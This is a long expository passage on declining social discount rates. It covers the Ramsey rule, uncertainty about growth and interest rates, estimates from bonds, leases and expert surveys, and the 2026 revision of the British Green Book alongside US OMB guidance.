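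The results are sensitive to μ. A pound in 200 years is worth 12.5p today if μ is 2.5, 25p if it is 3 and 50p if it is 3.5. If μ is 4 or above, the model gives no discounting at any horizon, which is a good reason not to take its numbers literally. Present values also shrink if the permanent change in the return comes later. If the return stays at 6% for 30 years first, a pound 100 years after the change is worth 6.6p today rather than 40p.

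The model also reverses the usual effect of μ. In the ordinary Ramsey rule, growth is given, and a higher μ raises the discount rate because richer descendants benefit less from an extra pound. Here the return on capital is given, growth follows from it, and a higher μ lowers the rate by putting more weight on worlds with poor returns. Whether a high μ favors the distant future therefore depends on whether growth or the return on capital is the underlying unknown.

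### Starting from uncertain growth

One can also derive a falling discount rate without choosing between averaging present values and averaging future values, by starting from consumption and including marginal utility from the beginning.

Let G be the total growth of consumption per person over t years, measured as the change in its logarithm. With marginal utility equal to c^(−μ), a certain pound in year t is worth

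e^(−δt) E[e^(−μG)]

today. Suppose G is normally distributed with mean gt and variance V. The expected value of e^(−μG) is then e^(−μgt + ½μ²V), and taking logarithms and dividing by −t gives

r(t) = δ + μg − ½μ²V/t

If growth is independent from year to year, with standard deviation σ, the yearly variances add up to V = σ²t, and

r = δ + μg − ½μ²σ²

This is the extended Ramsey rule. Economists call its last term prudence, because it reflects the extra saving people do when their future income is uncertain. If μ = 1 and future consumption is certain to be 100, an extra pound is worth 1/100. If consumption is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the pound is worth 1/75 on average, a third more, because an extra pound is worth much more when consumption is low.

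The prudence term is small when shocks are independent. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with μ = 2 in which the term lowers the discount rate only from 3.6% to 3.34% at every horizon.

Lasting uncertainty about average growth behaves differently. If the true average has a standard deviation of τ around the best estimate, an error of one percentage point repeats every year and adds up to 100 points over a century. The variance of the total is then V = σ²t + τ²t², and

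r(t) = δ + μg − ½μ²σ² − ½μ²τ²t

Good and bad years of growth partly cancel out, but a mistake about average growth affects every year, so its part of the prudence term grows with the horizon. With the Treasury's values (δ = 0.5%, μ = 1 and g = 2%), year-to-year volatility (σ = 2.8%) lowers the discount rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Uncertainty about the average (τ = 1 percentage point) lowers it by 0.05 points at ten years and 0.5 points at 100. Together they reduce the 100-year rate from 2.5% to 1.96%, which raises the present value of £1 billion due in 100 years from £82 million to £141 million.

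One source of τ is limited data. Arrow and colleagues describe a model of Weitzman's in which a planner estimates average growth from n past years, so that τ² = σ²/n. The extra term is then ½μ²σ² × t/n, so using a century of data to forecast a century ahead doubles the prudence term. Shocks that fade gradually have a more limited effect, as they do for interest rates. If 30% of each year's deviation carries over to the next, the prudence term roughly doubles, from a quarter of a percentage point to about half a point, and then levels off.

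### Do falling rates make people reverse their plans?

A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Critics say that falling discount rates make plans time-inconsistent, but whether they do depends on why the rate falls.

Freeman and Groom give an example in which the government discounts for pure time preference at 0.5% for 30 years and at zero after that, because it holds that the living may discount their own welfare but not that of later generations. With μ = 1 and growth of 2%, the forward rate is 2.5% for 30 years and then 2%. For £35, the government can buy either £100 in 40 years or £125 in 50 years. The present values are £38.67 and £39.58, so it chooses the £125.

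Thirty years later, new officials apply the same policy from their own starting date. The payments are now 10 and 20 years away, so both fall within the period discounted at 2.5%. The £100 is worth £77.88 and the £125 is worth £75.82, so the officials prefer the project their predecessors rejected. They have learned nothing about growth or returns that would explain the change. They disagree because their predecessors gave no weight to impatience after year 30, but the people alive in year 30 are as impatient as anyone was before. If society had become more patient by then, as Stefanski and Trew argue it has in the past, the officials would use 2% and keep the plan.

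Now suppose that the rate is known to be 2.5% for 30 years and will then become either 1% or 4% permanently, with equal probability. Averaging present values makes the £100 worth £37.20 today and the £125 worth £37.44, so the government again chooses the £125. In year 30 it learns the rate. At 1%, the £125 is worth £102.34 and the £100 is worth £90.48, so the government still prefers the £125. At 4%, the £125 is worth £56.17 and the £100 is worth £67.03, so it would prefer the £100. If it has learned nothing new by year 30, the £125 is worth £79.25 on average and the £100 is worth £78.76, so it still prefers the £125. Only new information can change the government's preference, and the government could not have predicted what it would learn.

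Arrow and colleagues accept this defense, but only if analysts update the schedule. A government that publishes a falling schedule and restarts it unchanged every year will reverse its plans just as the officials in Freeman and Groom's example did, even if the schedule originally came from uncertainty. A project that passes a cost-benefit test in one year could fail the same test ten years later. Arrow and colleagues note that regulators may update only rarely, and that Britain was still using its 2003 schedule when they wrote.

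### The panel of twelve and the remaining dissent

The 2012 paper by Arrow and colleagues came out of a September 2011 meeting at which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked 12 economists, including Weitzman and Gollier, how to discount benefits to future generations. The economists agreed that the Ramsey rule is a useful framework, and that theory provides "compelling arguments for a declining certainty-equivalent discount rate", provided the uncertainty about growth or returns persists.

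The panel's members disagreed about the values of δ and μ. Some thought these should express ethical judgements or public policy, and others wanted to infer them from financial markets. Because a schedule based on growth needs both values and is hard to defend to regulators, the panel suggested averaging present values over uncertain market interest rates as a second-best approach, less satisfactory in theory but easier to estimate.

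The panel unanimously agreed that disagreement about values is not uncertainty and should not produce a falling schedule of discount rates. This counts against Weitzman's own 2001 survey method, which mixed the two.

Support for falling rates remains broad. Of the 80 people who answered Freeman and Groom's 2026 survey question, 80% thought the British rate should vary with a project's length and 10% thought it should not. The respondents included academics, practitioners and government officials, but were not a random sample of economists.

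Gollier still objects to Weitzman's formula, but no longer because it makes the discount rate fall. Gollier (2016) argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that people who average present values ignore the link between future interest rates and future consumption. When shocks to growth persist, ignoring this link makes them time-inconsistent and leads them to give the distant future too little weight. On this view, no standard social preference supports averaging present values in general. This fits the earlier finding that the uncorrected formula is exact only for logarithmic utility.

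Szabolcs Szekeres rejects the falling rate. Szekeres (2017), in *Checking Gollier and Weitzman's solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier puzzle"*, put numbers into a model similar to Gollier and Weitzman's and reached the opposite conclusion. Szekeres (2020), in *The real solution of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle*, attributes the falling rate to a mathematical fallacy, since the average of the inverses of a set of numbers is not the inverse of their average. That inequality is true and explains why the two rules disagree, but it does not show which average to use. Gollier and Weitzman's proof shows this for a planner who satisfies its assumptions, because it derives both averages from the same welfare condition. An objector has to dispute one of those assumptions, and the most likely candidates are that society saves optimally and that the shock to returns is permanent.

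## How far the rate should fall

Averaging discount factors makes the rate fall, but how far depends on persistence, which economists have to estimate from data. Their estimates from interest rates, surveys of experts and consumption records differ widely.

### Two centuries of American interest rates

Newell and Pizer took the yield on high-quality, long-term US government bonds for every year from 1798 to 1999 and subtracted expected inflation, which they treated as zero before the 1950s. Rates fell gradually over the two centuries, with stretches of 20 to 40 years when they were one or two percentage points above or below that trend.

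Newell and Pizer fitted two main models to these data. In the mean-reverting model, the interest rate eventually returns to a long-run average. In the random-walk model there is no such average, so a shock moves the rate permanently. Both models use the logarithm of the rate, which keeps it above zero. Newell and Pizer then simulated 100,000 possible paths from each model, starting at 4% in 2000, and averaged the discount factors. These are the present values of $100:

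| Years away | Constant 4% | Mean-reverting | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $20.83 | $21.90 | $22.88 |
| 100 | $1.98 | $2.61 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.04 | $0.10 | $1.54 |
| 400 | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | $0.66 |

At 40 years, even the random walk adds only 10% to the value. It multiplies the value by 2.6 at 100 years, by 39 at 200 and by about 43,000 at 400. Mean reversion delays the effect by a century or two, so the value is multiplied by only 131 at 400 years. In the random-walk model the forward rate is 2% after 100 years and 1% after 200. In the mean-reverting model it stays above 3% for 200 years and reaches 1% only after 400.

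The two models differ in how much of one year's deviation carries over into the next. Newell and Pizer estimate this fraction at 0.976, with a standard error of 0.011. At 0.976, a deviation halves in about 29 years. It halves in about 15 years if the true fraction is two standard errors lower, and in about 350 years if it is two standard errors higher. Their tests could not rule out a fraction of exactly 1, which is a random walk. In a simpler version of the model, a fraction of 0.96 gives a forward rate of 3.6% after 100 years, while a fraction of 1 gives 1%. If deviations last 20 to 40 years, two centuries of data have room for only five to ten of them.

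Because the tests were inconclusive, Newell and Pizer asked what people should expect after 30 or 40 years of unusually low rates. They thought low rates would probably continue, so they preferred the random walk. It also did better in most of their forecasting tests. For example, when they fitted the mean-reverting model to the years before 1900, actual rates from the late 1930s onwards were below its 95% range.

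This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Newell and Pizer themselves calculate that someone who starts by giving the two models equal odds should end up giving the random walk a probability of 59%, and that someone who starts at 20% should end up at 26%.

Uncertainty about the rate has a much smaller effect on climate policy than one would expect from the multiples at 400 years. Newell and Pizer used a model by the economist William Nordhaus to estimate the damage in each future year from one more ton of carbon emitted in 2000. At a constant 4%, the present value of that damage is $5.74. When the rate is uncertain, the value rises by 14% to $6.52 with mean reversion and by 82% to $10.44 with a random walk. The effect is limited because much of the present value comes from damage in the first century, when the rate has not yet fallen far. Uncertainty adds more when the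 starting rate is high, because a high rate can fall further. With a random walk, it adds 95% to the value if the rate starts at 7%, and 56% if it starts at 2%.

### The same data with other models

Groom, Koundouri and colleagues (2004), in *How much does model selection affect the certainty equivalent rate?*, fitted three other plausible models to the same interest rates that Newell and Pizer used for their two. One lets the size of the yearly shocks change over time. Another, a regime-switching model, has the economy jump at random between a state in which rates average 3.3% and one in which they average 5.6%. The third, a state-space model, lets the strength of persistence drift from year to year.

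For three of the models, this is where the forward rate ends up and how the value of avoiding a ton of carbon emissions compares with its value at a constant 4%:

| Model | Forward rate in year 400 | Value of avoiding a ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-switching | 0.7% | 9% lower |
| Mean-reverting | 1.4% | 12% higher |
| State-space | 1.6% | 150% higher |

The model with the lowest final rate gives the lowest value, and the model with the highest final rate gives the highest, because when the rate falls matters more than where it ends. In the state-space model, the rate drops to about 2% within a century, while much of the damage is still to come. In the regime-switching model, it rises slightly during the first 40 years and falls mostly after that. Weitzman's theorem about the lowest possible rate is therefore a poor guide to most practical decisions, even very long-term ones.

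Groom and colleagues preferred the state-space model. The version of their paper published in 2007 repeats the 150% figure. They doubted that real interest rates could drift without limit for centuries with no economic force pulling them back. They also compared each model's forecasts with the forward rates implied by inflation-linked US government bonds over the next 30 years. The state-space model came closest, the regime-switching model usually came second, and Newell and Pizer's preferred random walk came last.

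The forecasting test covers only 30 years, though, and it compares forecasts with bond prices rather than with the interest rates that later occurred. Uncertainty makes cutting emissions 150% more valuable under one of its two best models and 9% less valuable under the other. Forecasting well for 30 years therefore does not seem to be much evidence that a model will be accurate for the next 300.

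### Real rates below zero

All of these models rule out negative real interest rates. Masoliver, Montero and colleagues (2018) argue in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* that this is a mistake. They subtracted actual inflation, smoothed over ten years, from interest rates in 14 countries, using records that span 87 to 318 years. Real rates were negative in 19% of years in the United States and 14% in Britain.

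Their model allows negative rates but has deviations fade quickly. The long-run discount rate is

m − k²/(2α²)

where m is the average interest rate, k is the size of the random shocks and α is the speed at which deviations fade. For the United States, m is 2.6%, k is 1.8% and 1/α is 5.6 years. The shocks lower the rate by half a percentage point, to 2.1%. For Britain, they lower it from 3.3% to 2.8%. The discount rate gets there within 30 years and then stops falling, whereas in Newell and Pizer's models it falls for centuries.

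Even so, $100 a century from now is worth about $12 today under the American figures, more than twice its value under Newell and Pizer's random walk. Most of the difference comes from the lower average rate, so the level of a discount rate schedule can affect the result more than its shape.

This approach has problems too. In five of the 14 countries the long-run rate is negative, which would make a distant pound worth more than a pound today. For Germany, where hyperinflation destroyed the value of bonds, it is −160%. Masoliver and colleagues do not recommend using such figures, because during hyperinflation people move their savings into land and gold, so bond returns understate what savers can earn. The results also depend on the period. When they split the American data into four equal parts, the long-run rate ranged from 0.3% to 3.8%.

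### Very long leases

Bond prices contain no direct information about discount rates beyond the maturity of the longest bond. House prices might, because in some places people can buy a home either outright (as a freehold) or on a lease of 99 or even 999 years. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel introduced this kind of evidence to the debate, and Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo (2022) used it in *Declining discount rates in Singapore's market for privately developed apartments*.

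The method compares the prices of a freehold and an otherwise identical lease. The difference is what buyers will pay now for the use of the home after the lease ends. If rents grow at a yearly rate g and buyers discount them at r, then rents after year T make up a share e^(−(r − g)T) of the freehold's price. A 100-year lease should cost 13.5% less than a freehold if r − g is 2%, but only 1.8% less if it is 4%.

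It is hard to turn such a price difference into a discount rate for public projects. The difference depends on r − g, so faster expected rent growth affects it in the same way as a lower discount rate. Rents are also risky, so r includes a risk premium, which may change with the horizon. Leases can come with ground rents, restrictions on the owner and a chance of renewal, all of which affect the price. Even a perfect estimate would describe what home buyers want for themselves and their heirs, which may differ from what a government owes to future generations.

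### What a spread of expert opinion measures

Weitzman's gamma discounting took its probabilities from a survey of 2,160 economists. The survey asked what real interest rate "should be used" for climate projects, and Freeman and Groom objected in a 2014 paper that this question was ambiguous. Some economists may have answered with a forecast of future interest rates, and others with a view about what we owe to later generations. An analyst needs to combine forecasts differently from ethical views.

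Suppose first that every answer is a forecast of the same quantity, the average interest rate over the next H years. One forecaster may be too high and another too low, so the average of many forecasts is more reliable than any one of them. If n forecasters make independent errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors average out to zero, then the average forecast has a variance of only σ²/n. The certainty-equivalent rate becomes

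R(H) = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

where r̄ is the average answer. With a standard deviation of 3% and 2,160 independent answers, the rate for a benefit a century away is only 0.002 percentage points below the average. Weitzman used the full spread of the answers as his measure of uncertainty, so in his method surveying more economists does not reduce it.

Economists read the same papers and study the same history, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore tried the extreme assumption that the 2,160 answers contain no more information than 12 independent ones. Even then, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. The social cost of carbon is $5.35 per ton, compared with $15.93 under gamma discounting and $5.71 at a constant 4%. If Britain's nuclear decommissioning costs are delayed by 50 years to represent the next generation of power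 stations, their present value is £4.9 billion, compared with £13.4 billion under gamma discounting.

If the answers instead express values, a larger survey measures the disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it. An average like Weitzman's can then produce a steeply falling schedule, but only if the government has a reason to settle the disagreement that way.

Freeman and Groom describe one possible reason, from a model by Jouini and colleagues. If the experts could trade consumption with one another, the impatient ones would sell their claims on the distant future to the patient ones, whose views would then determine the long-run rate. The result matches Weitzman's formula only if all the experts have logarithmic utility and each expert's wealth multiplied by their pure time preference is the same. Majority voting would instead select the median answer, and the rate would not fall.

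Weitzman's survey is weak evidence for a steep fall. If the answers are forecasts, the schedule is nearly flat. If they are value judgments, the fall comes from a rule for compromising between them, which is defensible in theory but which Freeman and Groom call contentious. Many answers were probably a mixture, since even an ethical view of the discount rate usually includes a forecast of growth. Freeman and Groom recommend treating the two parts separately, which also makes the schedule flatter.

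However, their argument does not show that the future is predictable, because the formula assumes that errors average out to zero, which fails if all the experts overlook the same thing. The spread of expert opinion may understate the uncertainty as easily as overstate it.

Economists also seem to disagree less than Weitzman's survey suggested. In the later survey by Drupp and colleagues, more than 90% of the experts found a rate between 1% and 3% acceptable. If the rate were permanently 1% or 3%, with equal probability, the certainty-equivalent rate would fall only from 2% to 1.57% after a century.

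### British consumption since 1830

In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom used growth in consumption per person instead of interest rates or opinions. If the discount rate comes from the Ramsey rule, the relevant uncertainty is about growth, so it makes sense to measure it from growth data. They used British data from 1830 to 2025, set pure time preference at 0.5% and μ at 1.3, and calculated spot rates for horizons of up to 300 years.

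They first measured ordinary persistence, using the last 50 years of data. Some of each year's deviation from average growth carries over to the next, but it soon fades. The resulting discount rate falls only from 2.812% for a benefit one year away to 2.790% for one 300 years away. Models in which the economy moves back and forth between good and bad periods also give a nearly constant rate.

One of the calculations even gives a discount rate that rises over time. British growth in 2025 was well below its estimated trend. If growth returns to that trend, people will soon be getting richer faster than they are now, so the rate should start low and then rise.

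The rate falls substantially only when Freeman and Groom assume that past conditions could become permanent. In their preferred model, average growth and volatility stay constant forever, but their values are unknown. Freeman and Groom draw the possible values from the different growth regimes of the last 50 years. The discount rate then falls from 2.637% at one year to 1.310% at 300 years.

They also tried two simpler ways of using the whole period since 1831. In the first, they searched for dates at which average growth changed and treated each period between those dates as a possible permanent future. In the second, they did the same with fixed 16-year blocks. The table shows spot rates with μ at 1.25, the value the review recommends, so they differ slightly from the figures above. The last column gives the present value of £1 billion in 125 years.

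| Model | 1 year | 30 years | 75 years | 125 years | 300 years | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persistence | 2.73% | 2.71% | 2.71% | 2.71% | 2.71% | £34 million |
| Preferred permanent model | 2.58% | 2.33% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 1.30% | £111 million |
| Periods between breaks | 1.91% | 1.78% | 1.61% | 1.47% | 1.27% | £159 million |
| 16-year blocks | 1.91% | 1.69% | 1.43% | 1.23% | 0.90% | £214 million |

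The last two models start lower because growth was slower over the whole period than in the last 50 years. From 1876 to 1925, for example, consumption per person grew by only about 0.4% a year. If growth returned to that level permanently, the Ramsey rate would be about 1%.

### Temporary or permanent

The fall in the British schedule therefore depends on a judgement about whether a change in growth can be permanent. Measuring persistence cannot settle this, because temporary and permanent changes can look very similar from one year to the next.

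Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, and its underlying average differs between eras with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between one year's growth and the next is then about 0.11. Freeman and Groom estimated a correlation of 0.12 from British consumption between 1948 and 2024, but could not statistically distinguish it from zero.

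A correlation of 0.11 could also come from shocks that almost disappear within three years. With μ at 1, fading shocks of this size would lower the 100-year discount rate by about 0.06 percentage points. If the correlation instead comes from a permanent difference in average growth, the reduction would be 0.54 points. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would need to compare many long eras, but two centuries contain only a few.

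The 2020 pandemic shows how much depends on this judgement. When Freeman and Groom used a statistical model to identify regimes in the last 50 years, it classified the collapse of 2020 as a regime of its own. That does little harm if regimes are temporary. But if the collapse could become permanent, with consumption shrinking every year as it did in 2020, long-run discount rates become implausibly negative. Freeman and Groom rejected that result and, in their preferred model, assumed that permanent average growth cannot be below zero. This limit is sensible, but they chose it rather than estimating it, and it helps determine how far the rate can fall.

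The data could also understate what is possible. AI might bring about a permanent change unlike anything since 1830, and none of these models includes a regime for that.

Freeman and Groom conclude that the rate should fall as the horizon lengthens, but more slowly than in the current British schedule, which is based on Newell and Pizer's American interest rates. That seems right, although the exact speed is much less certain than rates quoted to three decimal places suggest. A forecast of slower growth would also justify a lower long-term rate, even without uncertainty, and many respondents to their survey expect growth to slow over the next century.

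Freeman and Groom (2016), in *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, imagined a panel of economists who agree on some features of the probability distribution but not on its exact shape. They then calculated the highest and lowest discount rates consistent with what the panel agrees on. With Weitzman's survey data, if the panel agrees only on the mean, the social cost of carbon could be between $5 and $190 per ton. If the panel also agrees on the spread, the skew and the thickness of the tails, the range is still $13.6 to $46.1. The highest and lowest discount rates are very far apart for horizons beyond about 75 years, mainly because the economists can still disagree about the chance of extremely low rates.

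## British and American government guidance

The British and American governments issued new discounting rules in 2003. HM Treasury turned Weitzman's argument into a schedule of falling rates for all departments. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, cited the argument only as a reason an agency might try a lower rate. Britain kept its schedule almost unchanged for 23 years, then cut its main rate in October 2026. The United States adopted a declining schedule in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

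### The first declining schedule

The Green Book is the British Treasury's manual for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. Government departments must follow it for significant spending, and they also use it to assess regulations. Until 2003 it set a flat discount rate of 6%, part of which allowed for risk and for officials' habit of underestimating costs. The 2003 edition dealt with those problems separately and cut the rate to 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, with the rate falling in steps for later years. Britain was the first country to put a declining schedule into its official guidance, and France followed in 2005.

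The steps came from a 2002 report for the government by Oxera, an economics consultancy. Oxera based them on Newell and Pizer's simulations of American interest rates, so two centuries of US bond yields determined how Britain discounted the distant future. In 2008 the Treasury added a second schedule, at reduced rates, for some very long-term projects. The two schedules consist of these forward rates:

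| Years from now | Standard rate (2003) | Reduced rate (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.57% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | 1.71% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | 1.29% |
| 301 onwards | 1.0% | 0.86% |

For a benefit a century away, the cut in the headline rate from 6% to 3.5% mattered far more than the decline in the rate over time. At the old 6%, £1 billion in 100 years was worth £2.9 million today. A flat 3.5% would have raised that to £32 million, and the declining rate raised it to £51 million, about the same as a flat 3%. The decline matters more at longer horizons, making a benefit in 200 years worth six times as much as at a flat 3.5%, and one in 300 years 42 times as much.

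The discount rate in the standard schedule falls more slowly than in Newell and Pizer's random-walk model and faster than in their mean-reverting one. The data did not clearly favor either model, so a path between them was a reasonable compromise. But both models were based on American bond yields, which may not be good evidence about British growth.

The Treasury also restarted the schedule every year, a practice Arrow and colleagues warned about. In 2003, the year 2040 was 37 years away, so the forward rate for that year was 3%. By 2025, it was 15 years away and the rate had risen to 3.5%. British growth had slowed between those dates, which was a reason to lower the rate.

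### The reduced rate and the 125-year limit

The 2008 variant responded to an ethical objection to pure time preference, which accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the standard 3.5% rate. Many people who accept pure time preference within one lifetime reject it between generations. Officials therefore calculate the present value at the standard rates and again at reduced rates that exclude it. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* reserves this second calculation for proposals whose effects last more than 50 years and involve very large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations.

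The reduced rates differ slightly from those the Ramsey rule implies. Pure time preference is a separate term in that rule, so removing it should lower the rate by 0.5 percentage points at every horizon, to 3%, 2.5% and 2% for the first three periods. The Treasury instead multiplied every standard rate by 3.0/3.5, which lowers the rate by 0.43 points for years 31 to 75 and by only 0.14 points after year 300. At the reduced rates, £1 billion in 100 years is worth £77 million today, compared with £83 million if the full 0.5 points were subtracted throughout.

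In 2018 the Treasury ended the schedule at year 125. This removed every standard rate of 2% or less, the rates that Weitzman's argument had affected most.

Expert opinion still favored the remaining steps. In *Discounting for environmental accounts*, Freeman and Groom (2016) advised Britain's statistics office that the declining schedule was consistent with the best recent estimates. They also thought natural assets should be valued over their whole lives rather than only the next 50 years. In *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Barclay (2021) said that the headline rate had been 3.5% since 2003 and that no change was coming.

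### The 2026 review

By 2025 the Treasury was hearing complaints that its approach to discounting treated long-term projects unfairly. Dunton (2025) reported in *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* that ministers had asked Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to examine whether this approach fairly valued the distant benefits of "transformational investments".

The Treasury also asked whether it should switch to a social opportunity cost rate. The research center CETEx recommended keeping social time preference in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom agreed in their report of June 30, 2026, because the Green Book defines social value in terms of welfare. The choice made little difference in Britain because both methods gave a risk-free rate of about 2%.

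They started with the Ramsey rule. They replaced the Treasury's growth figure of 2%, the average for 1949 to 1999, with 1.5%, in line with the last 50 years and with official forecasts. With μ still at 1, this lowers the risk-free rate from 2.5% to 2%. Raising μ to 1.25 increases it to 2.375%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points as a prudence adjustment for rare economic disasters, which left 1.875%.

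Freeman and Groom treated that figure as approximate. They compared it with inflation-linked bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2%. They then added a 1% risk premium for typical projects, which gives 3%. The old 3.5% rate also included an extra 1%, but for catastrophic risk.

For standard projects they recommended these forward rates:

- 3% for years 0 to 30
- 2.5% for years 31 to 75
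- 2.25% for years 76 to 125

The risk addition stays at 1% throughout, so the risk-free part falls from 2% to 1.5% and then 1.25%. The total decline is 0.75 percentage points, compared with one point in the old schedule, because British consumption data supported a slower fall. Projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters would get a lower rate.

At the recommended rates, £1 billion is worth £412 million today if it arrives in 30 years, £136 million in 75 years and £78 million in 100. The old schedule gave £356 million, £94 million and £51 million. The recommended values are higher because the lower starting rate more than offsets the gentler decline. At 100 years, the recommended schedule gives almost exactly the same value as the 2008 reduced rates.

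Freeman and Groom would nevertheless abolish the 2008 test, along with every other sensitivity test of the discount rate. They regard a present value as the expected change in welfare, a single number that should reflect the Treasury's best view. They would have officials publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately.

Their argument is convincing for growth, because a declining schedule already averages over uncertain growth, and testing high and low growth rates as well could count the same uncertainty twice. It is less convincing for pure time preference, where the uncertainty is ethical, and Freeman and Groom themselves hold that averaging cannot remove ethical disagreement. A minister who thinks that all generations count equally would learn more from a second present value than from a list of undiscounted benefits.

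A single rate also hides the wide range of defensible rates. Freeman and Groom consider growth of 1% to 1.75% plausible, μ of 1 to 1.5, pure time preference of either zero or 0.5%, and a disaster adjustment of between zero and a full point. The combination that gives the lowest risk-free rate puts it at 0%, and the one that gives the highest puts it at 3.1%. These extreme combinations are unlikely, but the present value of a benefit a century away is about 22 times higher at 0% than at 3.1%.

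### Beyond year 125

After year 125, the review recommends replacing the discount rate with an explicit welfare analysis, in which officials estimate how well off people would be with and without the project in several possible futures and compare the totals. Freeman and Groom also want this analysis for the largest and most complex projects at any horizon, including nuclear decommissioning, because such projects are too large for ordinary discount factors.

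The cutoff matters little for most projects. For a project with a constant yearly benefit that never ends, the benefits after year 125 would make up about 5% of the total present value if the rate stayed at 2.25% from then on, and about 11% if it dropped to 1%. Preventing a catastrophe is different because the benefits are large as well as late. Their size would call for welfare analysis even if the catastrophe were only ten years away.

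Welfare analysis makes officials state their assumptions about future population and living standards. It also gives them more choices to make, so two departments could reach very different answers about the same risk. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, raised a related worry in *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, which asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to change society.

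### What the Treasury has adopted

The Treasury has adopted the 3% rate. It announced the cut on September 4, 2026, saying that transport, housing and social infrastructure would get a "fairer hearing", according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It added new text on discounting to the online edition of its manual, *The Green Book* (2013), on October 28, the day of the Budget, according to the edition's revision history. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reported that the Treasury published a 19-page response to the review the same day.

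The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also agreed to review the discount rate every five years. Before that, it had kept using a growth estimate based on the 20th century well into the 2020s.

The announced cut applies to the headline rate and does not commit the Treasury to 2.5% and 2.25% in later periods. Unless the Treasury confirms that it accepted these later rates, they are best read as proposals. A benefit of £1 billion in 100 years would be worth £59 million today if the new 3% rate were combined with the old later steps, and £78 million with the review's steps. Anyone valuing a benefit more than 30 years away therefore needs the discount factors in the October 2026 guidance.

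Comparisons with market interest rates can also mislead. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Hayden Holmes contrasts the Treasury's 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of about 5%. The bond yield includes expected inflation, which the Treasury's rate excludes, so the yield of about 2% on inflation-linked bonds is a closer comparison. The remaining gap of about one percentage point matches the addition for project risk.

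### Two American rates

In the United States, Circular A-4 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations. OMB issued it on September 17, 2003, and required agencies to calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%.

The 3% figure is a time preference rate, used for regulations that mainly reduce what people consume. OMB based it on the real return on long-term government debt, which had averaged about 3% since the early 1970s. The 7% figure is an opportunity cost rate, used for regulations that mainly displace private investment. It was OMB's estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital.

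Agencies can get opposite answers from the two rates. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and prevents a $1 billion loss in 50 years. The benefit is worth $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%, so it exceeds the cost only at the lower rate. Presenting both results is honest about the disagreement, but someone still has to choose between them.

For effects on later generations, the circular allows agencies to add a sensitivity test at a lower positive rate, and it mentions estimates of 1% to 3%. It explains Weitzman's reasoning that the effective rate falls over time toward the lowest rate with a substantial probability. But it contains no schedule of declining rates, and agencies must still report results at 3% and 7%.

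American officials used Newell and Pizer's results to set a constant discount rate rather than a schedule of declining rates. In 2010 a federal working group estimated the damage from carbon emissions at constant rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. It included the 2.5% rate to reflect uncertainty about future interest rates, and got it by averaging the results of the random-walk and mean-reverting models. A constant rate like this is simple to apply, but it discounts the next decade too little and the distant future too much.

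### The 2023 revision

OMB had based its 3% rate on real returns on government debt, but by the late 2010s those returns had fallen a long way and no longer supported that rate. In January 2017 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the lower rate should be at most 2%, and that the 7% rate was probably also too high.

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 with a rate of 1.7%, the recent 30-year average. After public comment and peer review, it issued the final circular on November 9, 2023, with a rate of 2%. The increase came largely from a change in how OMB measured inflation. At 2%, the $1 billion loss in 50 years had a present value of $372 million.

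The appendix to the revised guidance set out a schedule of declining discount rates for long-term effects. The forward rate was 2% until 2079, 1.9% from 2080, 1.8% from 2095, 1.7% from 2106 and 1.6% from 2116, with further small steps after that. The decline was slow and started late, so it raised the present value of $1 billion a century away only modestly, from $138 million at a constant 2% to about $153 million. Lowering the main rate from 3% to 2% had a much larger effect, raising that value from $52 million to $138 million.

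These steps used calendar years, whereas the British schedule counts years from the date of the appraisal. If OMB did not change its schedule, the rate for 2090 would be 1.9% whether an official did the appraisal in 2024 or 2060. This avoids the reversals that can occur when a schedule restarts with each appraisal.

The revision also dropped the 7% rate. OMB instead asked agencies to account for displaced investment by adjusting the cost. Suppose a dollar of capital earns 7% a year forever and its owners consume the return. At a 3% discount rate, those seven cents a year have a present value of $2.33. A rule that displaces $100 million of such investment therefore costs society $233 million in lost consumption. The analyst makes this adjustment once and then discounts everything at 3%.

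Discounting at 7% for a century amounts to the much stronger assumption that the owners would have reinvested every cent for 100 years, turning $100 million into about $87 billion. Few investments work like that, because people spend some of the returns. For its own adjustment, OMB asked agencies to test factors between 1 and 1.2, much smaller than the factor of 2.33 in this simple example.

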